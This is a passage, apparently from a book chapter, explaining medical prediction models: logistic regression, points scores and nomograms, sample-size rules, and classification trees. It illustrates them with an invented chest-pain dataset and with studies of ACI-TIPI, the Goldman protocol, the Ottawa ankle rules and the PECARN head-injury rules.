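where *p* is the probability of the outcome. A yes-or-no finding counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a measurement such as age enters as a number. The intercept b₀ is the log-odds for a patient whose predictors are all zero. The other weights are called coefficients. A weighted sum can take any value, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the model adds on the log-odds scale and converts the total at the end:

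*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

To see how maximum likelihood chooses the weights, start with any trial values. The formula then gives each of the 200 invented chest-pain patients a probability of a heart attack. For each patient who had one, take that probability, and for each of the others take one minus it. The product of these 200 numbers is the likelihood, the probability of exactly these outcomes if the trial weights were correct. The computer adjusts the weights step by step until no further change makes the likelihood larger. For the chest-pain data the result is

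log-odds = −3.06 + 3.58 × (ECG change) + 1.68 × (sweating).

A patient with both findings has log-odds of 2.20, so the odds are e^2.20, or about 9, and the risk is 9/10, or 90%. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds when that predictor rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The odds ratio is about 36 for an ECG change and 5.4 for sweating.

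Fitting the weights this way always makes the predicted risks add up to the observed number of attacks, both in the whole sample (40 attacks) and among patients with each finding (28 attacks with an ECG change and 24 with sweating). Naive Bayes doesn't guarantee this, and it predicts 25.3 attacks among the sweating patients instead of 24.

### The same sum with different weights

Naive Bayes has the same additive form, and its weights can be calculated from the logarithms in the earlier table. An ECG change adds 2.64 to the log-odds and a normal ECG subtracts 1.15, so the weight for an ECG change is the difference, 3.79. The weight for sweating is 2.05. The intercept, −3.28, is the sum of the prior log-odds and the two "absent" values.

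| | Intercept | ECG change | Sweating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −3.28 | 3.79 | 2.05 |
| Logistic regression | −3.06 | 3.58 | 1.68 |

If the two findings were independent within each disease group, both methods would produce the same weights. Because the findings occur together slightly more often than independence would predict, naive Bayes counts some of the evidence twice. Logistic regression avoids this by estimating the weight of each finding among patients who are alike in the other. An ECG change multiplies the odds by 36 among sweating patients and by 35.6 among the rest, and the fitted coefficient summarizes those two figures.

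On the admission form with two boxes for the same ECG, naive Bayes gives each box a weight of 3.79, or 7.58 in total. In logistic regression, any two weights that add up to 3.58, such as 3.58 and 0 or 1.79 and 1.79, fit the data equally well and give the right risks. The separate weights therefore have no meaning. Findings that nearly duplicate each other cause a milder form of this problem. Their combined weight is fairly stable, but their individual weights can vary greatly between samples.

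Joint estimation also makes missing findings harder to handle. If the ECG machine is broken, a user might leave the ECG term at zero, which is the value for a normal ECG. A sweating patient would then get a risk of 20%, instead of the 48% that naive Bayes gives by omitting the finding. A logistic model needs a second version without the ECG, or a method of filling in the missing value.

### Points and nomograms

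Few clinicians will calculate a power of e at the bedside, so the usual shortcut is to divide the coefficients by the smallest one and round. In the chest-pain model, 3.58/1.68 is 2.13, so an ECG change scores 2 points and sweating scores 1. Each point stands for 1.68 on the log-odds scale, and a small chart converts the total into a risk.

| Findings | Observed | Logistic regression | Points | Risk from points |
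|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG change and sweating | 90% | 90% | 3 | 88% |
| ECG change only | 62.5% | 62.6% | 2 | 57% |
| Sweating only | 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Neither | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 | 4.5% |

Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly here. The order of the four groups is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.88, and the largest error is about five percentage points. The loss can be greater when coefficients differ widely. If the model had a third predictor with a coefficient of 0.80, it would be worth 0.48 of a point, which rounds to zero, and the score would omit a finding that more than doubles the odds. A scale with one point for every 0.80 would keep it, giving the three predictors 4, 2 and 1 points, but larger totals are more tedious to add up.

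Measurements must also be grouped into bands before they can be given points. *Prediction of coronary heart disease using risk factor categories* (1998) describes how Framingham researchers did this, using data from 2,489 men and 2,856 women to build prediction tools from the blood pressure and cholesterol categories in national guidelines, which doctors already knew. The disadvantage is that everyone within a band gets the same points, while two people just either side of a boundary get different ones. The alternative was to use a calculator, which *Coronary risk prediction in adults (the Framingham Heart Study)* (1987) pointed out could easily be programmed with the full logistic function.

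A nomogram is a printed diagram that avoids most of the rounding. Each predictor has its own scale, whose length is proportional to its effect on the log-odds. The reader marks the patient's value on each scale, adds up the points shown above the marks, and finds the total on a last scale marked with risks. If an ECG change is worth 100 points, sweating is worth 47, and a total of 147 corresponds to a risk of 90%. A continuous measurement doesn't need to be divided into bands, since its scale can show every value.

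*Comparative Analysis for Computer-Based Decision Support* (McCabe, Olier and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis in a database of 4,796 people. The researchers judged the logistic risk score the most natural fit with clinical reasoning because it shows the weight of evidence for the diagnosis. This was their own assessment of the explanations, not a finding from an experiment with doctors.

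### Misreading a coefficient

A coefficient describes an association among the patients in the data, not the effect of a predictor on a patient. Sweating has an odds ratio of 5.4 in the chest-pain model, but stopping the sweating would not prevent a heart attack.

The mistake is less obvious when the predictor could plausibly be a cause. Davey Smith (2019), in *Post–Modern Epidemiology*, recalls that critics attacked the statistical search for "independent" risk factors almost as soon as researchers took it up. One of them, E. A. Murphy, wrote that a formula could predict excellently and still offer "no insights whatsoever" into causes. Later evidence gave the critics some support. Observational studies had linked a diet rich in beta-carotene, a plant pigment, with slightly less cancer, but randomized trials did not confirm a protective effect. The same happened with vitamins C and E for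 heart disease. A model that only ranks patients by risk can safely use such an association as long as it persists, but a doctor who tells a patient to change the predictor is assuming that it is a cause, which the regression has not established.

The size of a coefficient also depends on which other predictors are in the model. If sweating were left out, the weight of an ECG change would rise from 3.58 to 3.79. The change can be much larger when predictors are correlated, and *Interpreting multiple logistic regression coefficients in prospective observational studies* warns that this makes their coefficients difficult to interpret. Among Framingham men, for example, blood levels of triglycerides (a type of fat) and of HDL cholesterol had a correlation of −0.45. Men with the same HDL level therefore differed less in their triglycerides than men overall, which left less information about what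 triglycerides add. A small coefficient in such a model is weak evidence that the predictor is unimportant.

The size of a coefficient also depends on the variable's units. A coefficient of 0.02 per millimetre of mercury of blood pressure is much smaller than 1.68 for sweating, but a difference of 50 millimetres adds 1.0 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7.

Perhaps the most common error is reading an odds ratio as a ratio of risks. An odds ratio of 36 for an ECG change does not mean that a patient with the change is 36 times as likely to be having a heart attack as one without it.

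| Comparison | Risks | Ratio of risks | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG change or not, no sweating | 62.5% and 4.5% | 14 | 35.6 |
| ECG change or not, sweating | 90% and 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| Sweating or not, normal ECG | 20% and 4.5% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Sweating or not, ECG change | 90% and 62.5% | 1.4 | 5.4 |

Sweating multiplies the odds by about the same factor whatever the ECG shows, but it multiplies the risk by 4.5 with one ECG result and by only 1.4 with the other. The second increase is smaller because those patients already have a risk of 62.5% without sweating, and no risk can exceed 100%. The odds ratio and risk ratio are close only when the outcome is rare in both groups being compared. Clinicians can avoid the problem by looking at the predicted risks.

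### Removing race from a childbirth calculator

A visible coefficient can at least be challenged, as happened with a calculator that an American research network published in 2007 for women who have had a caesarean. Many of these women consider a vaginal birth to avoid the risks of repeat surgery, and the calculator estimates their chance of success. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* lists the calculator's inputs as age, body mass index, earlier vaginal births, earlier vaginal births after a caesarean, the reason for the previous caesarean, and race and ethnicity.

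The last of these lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women, as *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* describes. If the other predictors give a woman a 70% chance of success, even a modest race coefficient, say −0.7, reduces it to 54%. That could discourage her or her doctor from attempting a vaginal birth.

Vyas and colleagues objected that including race treats a social category as biological, when it stands in for the effects of racism on health. Their objection is partly about what the coefficient means, since an association between race and past outcomes may reflect how hospitals treated women. A calculator that repeats the association may help perpetuate that treatment. In 2021 the network issued a new version without race and ethnicity. Critics could identify the race and ethnicity terms because the formula was public, unlike some regressions used in hospitals,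 such as the software company Epic's sepsis model.

*Automating Racism*, an interview study of pregnant patients who encountered the calculator, notes that deleting the term may not affect predictive accuracy, but that the remaining inputs can still carry the effects of discrimination. The new version treats every previous caesarean as medically necessary, although Black and Hispanic women undergo more unnecessary ones. When developers drop a predictor and refit the model, correlated predictors also take on part of its weight, just as the ECG coefficient grows when sweating is left out.

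Clinicians also have to learn that a calculator has changed. In 2022 NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system with about 25,000 births a year, began a programme that included surveying staff on whether they knew about the revised version.

### Curves and interactions

In its plain form, logistic regression assumes that each extra unit of a measurement changes the log-odds by the same amount. Often this is roughly true. It fails badly for something like blood potassium, where both low and high values are dangerous. A straight line fitted to such data may be almost flat, and the model would then treat potassium as irrelevant. The developer can add a curve, for instance through a squared term. Suppose the log-odds of a dangerous heart rhythm were

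−4 + 1.5 × (potassium − 4)².

The risk would be 1.8% at a potassium of 4 and 7.6% at either 3 or 5. A reader can still follow this, though more easily from a graph than from the coefficient. Generalized additive models, a later extension, fit such a curve for every predictor.

The model also assumes that each finding multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the other findings are. If it does not, the developer can add an interaction, a further term that counts only when both findings are present:

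log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + c·x₁x₂.

Breslow and Day show that e^c is the factor by which the joint odds ratio differs from the product of the separate ones. In the chest-pain data it is 36/35.6, or 1.01, so the interaction adds almost nothing to the simple model, which already fits well. With c included, the model has four numbers for four groups of patients, so it reproduces their risks exactly but no longer simplifies the table. Including c also makes b₁ the effect of an ECG change only in patients who are not sweating, so it is wrong to read it as the effect in all patients.

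Researchers have to think of these terms in advance. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, list this dependence on the researcher's judgement as a central difference from more flexible methods, which find curves and interactions automatically. Each term tested gives the model another chance to fit accidents of the sample. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers, counts as a further variable every transformation and interaction that the developers examined, including those they later discarded.

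### Penalties and the number of patients

Penalizing large coefficients is one way to reduce overfitting. Fitting then maximizes the logarithm of the likelihood minus a penalty, so a coefficient grows only if the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients and shrinks them all. The LASSO penalizes their absolute sizes and can set some to exactly zero, which removes those predictors and shortens the model. With the doubled ECG box, ridge regression would divide the weight equally between the two boxes, because two moderate coefficients have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. Shrinkage makes the predicted risks less extreme, but it also deliberately makes the coefficients too small, so they are no longer straightforward estimates of the odds ratios.

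Penalties do not make up for a lack of data, because the right amount of shrinkage must be estimated from the sample, and a small sample gives an unreliable estimate (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*).

For decades, developers relied on a rule of thumb that a model needs ten patients with the outcome for each candidate predictor. Dhiman and colleagues say this rule has no sound rationale for prediction models. They favour a calculation published by Riley and colleagues in 2019. It finds the smallest sample that meets three conditions. The expected shrinkage of the coefficients should be no more than 10%. Nagelkerke's R², a standard measure of fit, should fall by no more than 0.05 after correction for overfitting. The sample should also be large enough to estimate the average risk to within five percentage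 points.

In one of their examples, a model has 19 coefficients to estimate, 18.5% of patients have the outcome, and the predictors are fairly informative. The three conditions require 378, 488 and 232 patients, so the study needs 488, of whom about 91 would have the outcome. That is fewer than five per coefficient, half of what the old rule demands. The rule can also be too lenient. The invented chest-pain data have 20 heart attacks per predictor, twice the traditional minimum. But the number of patients needed to estimate a 20% risk to within five points is

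(1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 246,

and the data contain only 200. The coefficients are imprecise as well. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of an ECG change, which the fit puts at 36, runs from about 13 to about 100.

Dhiman and colleagues applied the sample-size calculation to logistic models published in July 2020. Only nine of the 119 studies justified their sample size. Ninety-four studies had enough published detail to calculate a minimum, and 69 of these (73%) had used too few patients. The median requirement was 211 patients with the outcome, and the median shortfall was 75. Some older studies had more data. *Multivariate prediction of coronary heart disease in the Western Collaborative Group Study* (1976) used seven risk factors and included 257 men with heart disease, or about 37 per factor.

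The median reported AUC was 0.83 in the studies with too few patients and 0.84 in the others, so the problem could not be detected from the AUC. An acceptable AUC also does not mean that an individual's estimated risk is stable. Hu and colleagues explain that if developers repeated the whole procedure on another sample of the same size from the same population, the same patient could receive a substantially different risk. A doctor can trace every step of a small-sample model's calculation without being able to tell that the weights are largely due to chance. More flexible methods are usually even less stable in small samples. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest, an opaque model that averages many classification trees, could need more than 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression.

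### A risk printed on the ECG

One logistic model for chest pain was tested in a trial of more than 10,000 patients. It was meant to help emergency doctors recognize acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden lack of blood supply to the heart that occurs in heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors who fear missing this condition admit many patients who do not have it.

An early version appeared to reduce needless admissions but was awkward to use. According to the trade report *Predictive instrument aids triage in ED*, doctors did not want to carry the calculator it required. Hospitals then put the probabilities on a wall chart, but staff pinned other notices over it. In 1993 manufacturers built the formula into a computerized ECG machine, which printed the probability at the top of the tracing. The developers called this version the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument,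 or ACI-TIPI, because it works equally well at the bedside and afterwards from the records. According to *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, the published equation can produce at most 128 different probabilities, as many as seven yes-or-no questions would allow.

*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports the controlled trial, which covered 10,689 patients with chest pain or similar symptoms in the emergency departments of 10 American hospitals. The machine either printed the probability on a patient's ECG or left it out, and the doctor decided whether to send the patient home, to an ordinary ward, to a telemetry unit (where staff monitor the heart continuously) or to the more intensive coronary care unit. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of patients, first for those without the printed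 probability and then for those with it. Stable angina is chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion.

| Patients | Setting | Coronary care unit | Telemetry unit | Sent home | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ischaemia | Large coronary care unit, small telemetry unit | 15% → 12% | – | 49% → 52% | 0.09 |
| No ischaemia | Unsupervised residents, all hospitals | 14% → 10% | 39% → 31% | 45% → 56% | 0.008 |
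| Stable angina | Large coronary care unit | 26% → 13% | – | 20% → 22% | 0.02 |
| Stable angina | Large telemetry unit | – | 68% → 59% | 10% → 21% | 0.02 |

Residents (doctors still in specialist training) changed their decisions the most when they worked without supervision. With the printed risk, they sent home 11 more of every 100 patients without ischaemia, a relative increase of 25% (95% confidence interval 8% to 45%). The comparison for hospitals with large coronary care units, which was not limited to residents, showed a change in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

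The instrument did not appear to make doctors less careful with patients who needed admission. Among those with a heart attack or unstable angina, 96% went to a coronary care or telemetry unit whether or not the machine printed their risk.

These are subgroup results, and a trial that examines several subgroups is more likely to find a difference in one of them by chance. A simple correction for the four comparisons in the table multiplies each p-value by four. The residents' result remains significant (p = 0.032), while the two for stable angina rise to 0.08. Residents working alone also plausibly had the most to gain, since they had neither long experience nor a senior colleague to consult. Unlike the junior doctors with the Leeds program, they did not have to enter data or remember to consult a computer, because the risk was on a sheet of paper they had to read anyway.

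The trial report estimates that wide use of ACI-TIPI could prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary hospital admissions a year in the United States, or roughly 3% of the about 6 million people a year who came to emergency departments there with such symptoms. This is close to the three-point rise in discharges in the first row of the table, for which the p-value was 0.09.

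## Classification trees and emergency-room rules, from the 1980s

ACI-TIPI printed a risk on the tracing, and the doctor still had to decide where the patient should go. A classification tree can provide that decision directly, because it sorts patients into a few groups and a hospital can assign an action to each. A tree can also detect interactions that nobody proposed in advance, because the questions can differ between branches.

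CART, short for classification and regression trees, is the standard way to build a classification tree. The statisticians Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone described it in a 1984 book. Medical papers often call the technique recursive partitioning.

### Growing the tree

CART starts with all patients in one group and searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates those with the outcome from those without it. A finding such as sweating gives one possible question, while a measurement such as age can give many. If the 200 invented chest-pain patients had 60 different ages, the computer would try all 59 cut-offs between neighbouring ages.

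Candidate questions are compared by how mixed the resulting groups are, and the usual measure is the Gini impurity. For a group with a share *p* of attacks, it is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability that two patients picked at random from the group, with the first put back before the second pick, have different outcomes. It is 0 when all patients have the same outcome and peaks at 0.5 when half of them have an attack. For the 200 patients, it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.320. Each question produces two groups, and CART averages their impurities, weighted by group size.

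| Question | Attacks if yes | Impurity | Attacks if no | Impurity | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG change? | 28 of 36 | 0.346 | 12 of 164 | 0.136 | 0.173 |
| Sweating? | 24 of 50 | 0.499 | 16 of 150 | 0.191 | 0.268 |

The ECG question lowers the impurity more, so it comes first. CART then repeats the search within each of the two new groups. Only sweating is left, and splitting both groups on it gives the four groups of the original table. As before, only the group with neither finding (6 attacks in 134 patients, or 4.5%) falls below the 4.8% threshold and is sent home.

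The admission form with two boxes for the same ECG does not cause problems for a tree. CART divides the patients by the first box and leaves out the second, which cannot divide them any further. A finding that is missing from a tree can therefore still be related to the disease.

A broken ECG machine is harder to deal with. CART looks for a substitute question whose answers mostly match the ECG results. Sweating matches the ECG in 154 of the 200 patients, but assuming that every ECG is normal would be right for 164, so CART rejects sweating as a substitute and sends the patient down the larger branch. The tree then gives a sweating patient a risk of 20%, as does the logistic model with its ECG term left at zero.

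### Pruning it back

With thirty predictors instead of two, CART could keep splitting until each group held only a few patients, and the tree would then fit chance patterns in the sample. Stopping as soon as a question brings no improvement would limit this, but it can end the splitting too early. As before, a missed heart attack counts as 20 and a false alarm as 1, and each final group gets the action with the lower total penalty.

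| Questions in the tree | Final groups | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone stays) | 1 | 160 |
| ECG | 2 | 160 |
| ECG, then sweating if the ECG is normal | 3 | 152 |
| ECG, then sweating for everyone | 4 | 152 |

The ECG question saves nothing by itself, because both of its groups, with risks of 77.8% and 7.3%, are above the threshold. Only when sweating follows is there a group that can go home. CART therefore grows a tree that is too large and prunes it afterwards. Cost-complexity pruning removes branches so as to minimize

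R(T) + α × |T|,

where R(T) is the cost of the tree's errors, |T| is the number of final groups and α is a penalty for each group. In the example, any α between 0 and 4 favours the tree with three groups, and a larger α removes both questions.

CART chooses α by cross-validation, because extra groups never worsen a tree's fit to the sample that produced it. It divides the patients into, say, ten parts, grows and prunes trees on nine of them, and measures the misclassification cost on the tenth. Each part serves once as the test set, and CART then prunes the tree grown on all the patients using the α with the lowest average cost. Many analysts prefer the smallest tree whose cost is within one standard error of the lowest. Cross-validation would probably lead to pruning the invented tree, since its cost reduction of 8 depends on a single heart attack.

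The weights for the two kinds of error must be set before the tree is pruned. If both kinds counted equally, the tree would make 20 errors with the ECG alone and 20 with sweating added, so pruning would remove sweating. The lowest-risk group would then have a risk of 7.3%, and no patient could be sent home at a threshold of 4.8%. A hospital that uses a regression can change its threshold without changing the model, but pruning a tree may have removed the group that a new threshold requires.

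CART can also predict a number, such as days in hospital. It does this with a regression tree, which predicts the average for each final group. CART chooses the question that leaves the smallest sum of squared differences between patients' values and their group's average. Suppose three patients under 60 stayed for 1, 2 and 3 days and three older patients stayed for 8, 9 and 13. The squared differences from the overall average of 6 days add up to 112, but splitting the patients by age reduces the sum to 16, because the differences are then measured from the group averages of 2 and 10 days. For an outcome coded as 0 or 1, this criterion ranks questions exactly as the Gini impurity does.

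### The Goldman chest-pain tree

Olshen had worked on a medical tree before the CART book appeared. With Goldman, Jarret and other colleagues, he co-wrote *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (1982), which used data on 482 patients with chest pain at one hospital to build a flowchart for recognizing heart attacks from nine clinical factors. On 468 patients at a second hospital, the flowchart did as well as the physicians.

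Combining the two did better than either alone. Sensitivity stayed the same, while specificity, the share of patients without a heart attack who were kept out of intensive care, rose from 67% to 77%. The tree also identified 107 patients of whom only 5% had a heart attack. Goldman and colleagues suggested that these patients might go to a less intensive ward, but they did not consider the protocol ready for routine use.

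A new version followed, built on 1,379 patients at two hospitals. In *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients*, Goldman, Cook and colleagues (1988) tested it on 4,770 patients at six hospitals, four of them community hospitals. Its sensitivity was 88.0%, against 87.8% for the physicians' decisions about who should go to the coronary care unit, and its specificity was 74%, against 71%. Following the tree alone would have cut coronary care admissions of patients without a heart attack by 11.5%. The tree therefore had a small advantage over physicians, but the study did not test whether physicians would decide better with the tree in front of them.

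Ten years later the protocol was still not in wide use. Qamar, McPherson and colleagues (1999), in *The Goldman algorithm revisited*, applied it to 200 patients whom physicians had admitted to coronary care with a suspected heart attack. The tree classified 167 of them as having a heart attack, including all 137 who did. The other 33 admissions, or 16.5%, were avoidable.

These 200 patients were unusual because more than two thirds of them had the disease. Qamar and colleagues also reviewed the records of 762 patients with chest pain whose admitting diagnosis was something else. The tree identified 23 of the 27 who turned out to have had a heart attack, so its perfect record held only among patients whom physicians already suspected of having one. Whether catching the 23 would be worthwhile depends on how many of the remaining 735 patients the tree would also have flagged.

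### Getting physicians to use it

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested whether giving physicians risk estimates and recommendations for patients with chest pain changed care. Physicians at a teaching hospital received this information in the emergency department and, for admitted patients, each day before morning rounds. Five-week periods with the information alternated with five-week control periods, and the cycle ran six times. The researchers used only flowsheets and stickers and never spoke to the physicians about a patient.

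The information made no difference to the care of the 1,921 patients. Physicians admitted 52% of patients when they had the information and 51% when they did not. In both cases, they sent 10% to coronary care, and the average stay was 4.9 days. Even low-risk patients, for whom the recommendations should have mattered most, received the same care.

Physicians may hardly have looked at the protocol. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had attached a validated chest-pain rule to the back of the data forms in a university emergency department. Physicians reported looking at it for 115 of 252 patients and changing one decision because of it. More senior physicians used it less. In their review *Evaluation of the Patient with Acute Chest Pain*, Lee and Goldman (2000), two of the protocol's developers, acknowledge that such algorithms have little effect on clinicians who have not been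 trained to use them. Physicians are busy, doubt the algorithm's value, or worry about the legal and clinical consequences of sending home someone who turns out to have had a heart attack.

Cook County Hospital in Chicago took a more forceful approach with a different flowchart, which Goldman's group had published in 1996. It predicts major complications within 72 hours, such as cardiac arrest, rather than the heart attack itself. The group developed it on 10,682 patients and validated it on another 4,676, according to *Factors identified that predict the need for ICU admission of ER patients*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ. The first two questions are whether the ECG suggests a heart attack and whether it suggests poor blood supply to the heart. The rest depends on how many of three risk factors the patient has: low blood pressure, fluid sounds high in both lungs, and unstable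 heart disease. A patient with a reassuring ECG and no risk factors has a risk of major complications below 1%.

Reilly (1999), in *Performance and potential impact of a chest pain prediction rule*, first checked the flowchart on 207 patients at Cook County without showing it to the physicians in charge. The AUC was 0.84, slightly above the original study's 0.80. The flowchart would have sent 65 fewer patients to a telemetry unit, and none of those 65 had a major complication. But 27% of the patients at very low risk needed a hospital bed for some other illness, which the flowchart does not cover. Specificity rose from 47% to 55% when the researchers standardized the reading of ECGs and the definition of unstable angina; shared definitions had also mattered for the Leeds program.

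After three months of pilot testing and training, the hospital made the flowchart its standard of care. *Impact of a clinical decision rule on hospital triage of patients* (2002) compares the 207 earlier patients with 1,008 seen after the change. Among patients with no major complication, physicians sent 36% to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward, up from 21%. The whole improvement came from patients at very low risk. According to *Decision Rule Improves Cardiac Triage* (2003), a commentary on the results, physicians used the flowchart for 83% of patients, and the form had a space for explaining any decision that departed from the flowchart.

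The evidence on safety is much weaker. Physicians placed 8 of 9 patients with complications in a monitored bed before the change and 33 of 35 after it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points worse to 39 better. Washington University's *Critical Review Form* (2019) compares the complication rates with those in the original study. The two middle risk groups were out of order this time, with complications in 6% of the low-risk group but only 4% of the moderate-risk group. With 35 complications in four groups, this may be chance.

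The two periods began more than two years apart, and other things at the hospital may have changed in that time. Even so, the contrast with the 1995 trial is sharp. Physicians in the earlier trial were given stickers, whereas those at Cook County had training, a one-page form to fill in and their department's support.

### Ankle injuries and a rule with one exit

If missing a case is so much worse than a false alarm that only patients at almost no risk can go without a test, nearly every final group in the tree leads to testing. The tree then reduces to a checklist on which any "yes" means the patient is tested. The best-known emergency rules have this form, as does the chest-pain example at the 4.8% threshold, where only patients with neither finding go home.

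In the early 1990s, nearly everyone who came to an emergency department with an injured ankle had an X-ray, although fewer than 15% had a fracture. For *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992), physicians in Ottawa recorded 32 standardized findings in 750 adults before any X-ray. The researchers then used logistic regression and recursive partitioning to derive a rule that identified all 70 significant ankle fractures. Under this rule, patients with pain near the ankle bones needed an X-ray if they were 55 or older, had tenderness at particular points on the bone, or could not put weight on the foot. The rule's specificity was only 40.1%, but it would still have avoided 36% of ankle X-rays.

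A rule usually looks perfect on the patients it was derived from, so it needs testing on new ones. *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993) reports such a test on 1,032 patients. The ankle rule again detected every one of 121 fractures, and the companion rule for the middle of the foot detected 98% of 49. The team then used these patients to refine both rules by recursive partitioning, which removed the age criterion, and tested the refined rules on 453 more patients without missing a fracture. Physicians who applied the original ankle rule to the same patient agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

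In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995) then introduced the rules at eight Canadian hospitals. The intervention was a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and two posters in each department. Physicians ordered an ankle X-ray for 82.8% of 6,288 patients in the year before and 60.9% of 6,489 in the year after. The share fell at every hospital and among every type of physician. Patients without a fracture spent 54 minutes in the department if they had no X-ray and 87 if they had one.

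The researchers later reached 1,301 patients who had gone home without an X-ray. Only seven had a fracture, and the physician had applied the rules correctly in just one of these cases. All seven healed normally. In six other cases, out of 1,090 important fractures, the rules indicated no X-ray but the physician ordered one anyway, usually because of severe swelling. The hospitals had no figures for missed fractures in the year before, so it is not known whether the rate changed.

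Stiell and colleagues attribute the success partly to the form of the answer, since a busy clinician may find "X-ray or no X-ray" easier to act on than a probability of fracture. The stakes are also lower than in chest pain, because a fracture missed for a week usually does little harm, while a missed heart attack may be fatal.

In *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*, Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues (2003) pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients. The rules missed a fracture in 47 patients. A negative result had a likelihood ratio of about 0.08. If 15% of patients have a fracture, the odds after a negative result are 0.176 × 0.08 = 0.014, which is a risk of 1.4%. Specificity ranged from 10% to 79% between studies. Bachmann and colleagues suspect this is because examiners differ in how firmly they press and patients differ in how readily they express pain. The rules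 seem to be safe almost everywhere, but the number of X-rays they save depends on who applies them.

### Head injuries in children

A CT scan shows bleeding in the brain, but its radiation slightly raises a child's later risk of cancer. The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of North American emergency departments, sought to identify children who could safely skip the scan. Kuppermann, Holmes and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries*, enrolled 42,412 children who were alert or nearly so after a blow to the head. Physicians scanned 35% of them, but only 376 of all the children enrolled (0.9%) had an important brain injury, meaning one that led to death, brain surgery, more than a day on a breathing tube or at least two nights in hospital.

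The network used recursive partitioning on about four fifths of the children and kept the rest for validation. It made separate six-finding rules for two age groups. A child of two or older is at very low risk if mental status is normal and there is no loss of consciousness, vomiting, severe headache, sign of a fracture at the base of the skull or severe cause of injury, such as a fall from a height. The rule for younger children relies on what an adult can observe, including swelling of the scalp and whether the parents think the child is behaving normally.

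| Validation | Children | Injuries found | Children cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years, 2009 | 2,216 | 25 of 25 | 1,176 (53%) |
| 2 years and older, 2009 | 6,411 | 61 of 63 | 3,800 (59%) |
| 2 years and older, 2024 | 14,352 | 168 of 170 | 6,017 (42%) |

The last row comes from *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (2024), a validation study summarized by NICHD, the US institute for child health. Neither of the two children the rule missed needed surgery, according to Medical Xpress' *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries* (2024). In 2009, the rules also missed no child who needed brain surgery.

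The sample had to be very large because the injuries are so rare. Although the rule found all 25 injuries in the youngest children, the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 86%, so the 2009 data alone could not exclude the possibility that it misses one injury in seven. The *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* list an independent test that also found a sensitivity of 100% in 2,428 children, but it included only 19 injuries.

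A positive result is weak evidence of an injury. Of the 1,040 younger children with at least one of the findings, 25 (2.4%) had an important injury. The rule is meant to avoid unnecessary scans, so physicians don't scan all of these children. They scan those with the most worrying findings, such as abnormal mental status, and otherwise weigh their own experience, the parents' wishes and whether the child is getting worse.

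About one in five of the older children who had a scan in 2009, and one in four of the younger ones, met the criteria for very low risk, so some scans could have been avoided. Between 2011 and 2014, PECARN ran a nonrandomized trial at five children's emergency departments and eight general ones to test whether software could reduce these scans. At most sites, the electronic record displayed the child's risk and a recommendation about scanning. Among children at very low risk, scanning fell by only a few percentage points at two of the children's departments with the software, and the general departments showed no consistent fall.

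Results were similar at a hospital in Beirut that adopted the rules in 2013. *Does implementation of the PECARN rules for minor head trauma improve patient-centered outcomes* reports that the share of children scanned fell from 21.6% to 18.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among children under two, it fell from 25.2% to 16.5% (p = 0.03). The Ottawa rules removed 22 X-rays per 100 patients, but nearly every patient had been getting one before. Where physicians already scan only one child in five, and very few low-risk children, even a perfect rule cannot remove many scans.

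### Unstable trees and sharp cut-points

The questions in a tree look more certain than the data justify. Suppose the staff had also recorded whether the chest pain spread to the left arm, and found that it did in 27 of the 40 patients with an attack and 8 of the 160 without. Splitting on arm pain would lower the impurity to 0.181, compared with 0.173 for the ECG, so the ECG would still come first. But if a second cardiologist reread the tracings and judged two of the 28 ECG changes in attack patients to be normal, the ECG's figure would rise to 0.189 and arm pain would come first.

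Every later question then applies to different groups of patients, so correcting two readings out of 200 may change the rest of the tree too. The same correction would change the weights of a logistic regression only a little. The two trees might make similar predictions for most patients, but a clinician who had learned that "the ECG comes first" would have learned more about this sample than about heart attacks. A random forest is much more stable, but it is opaque.

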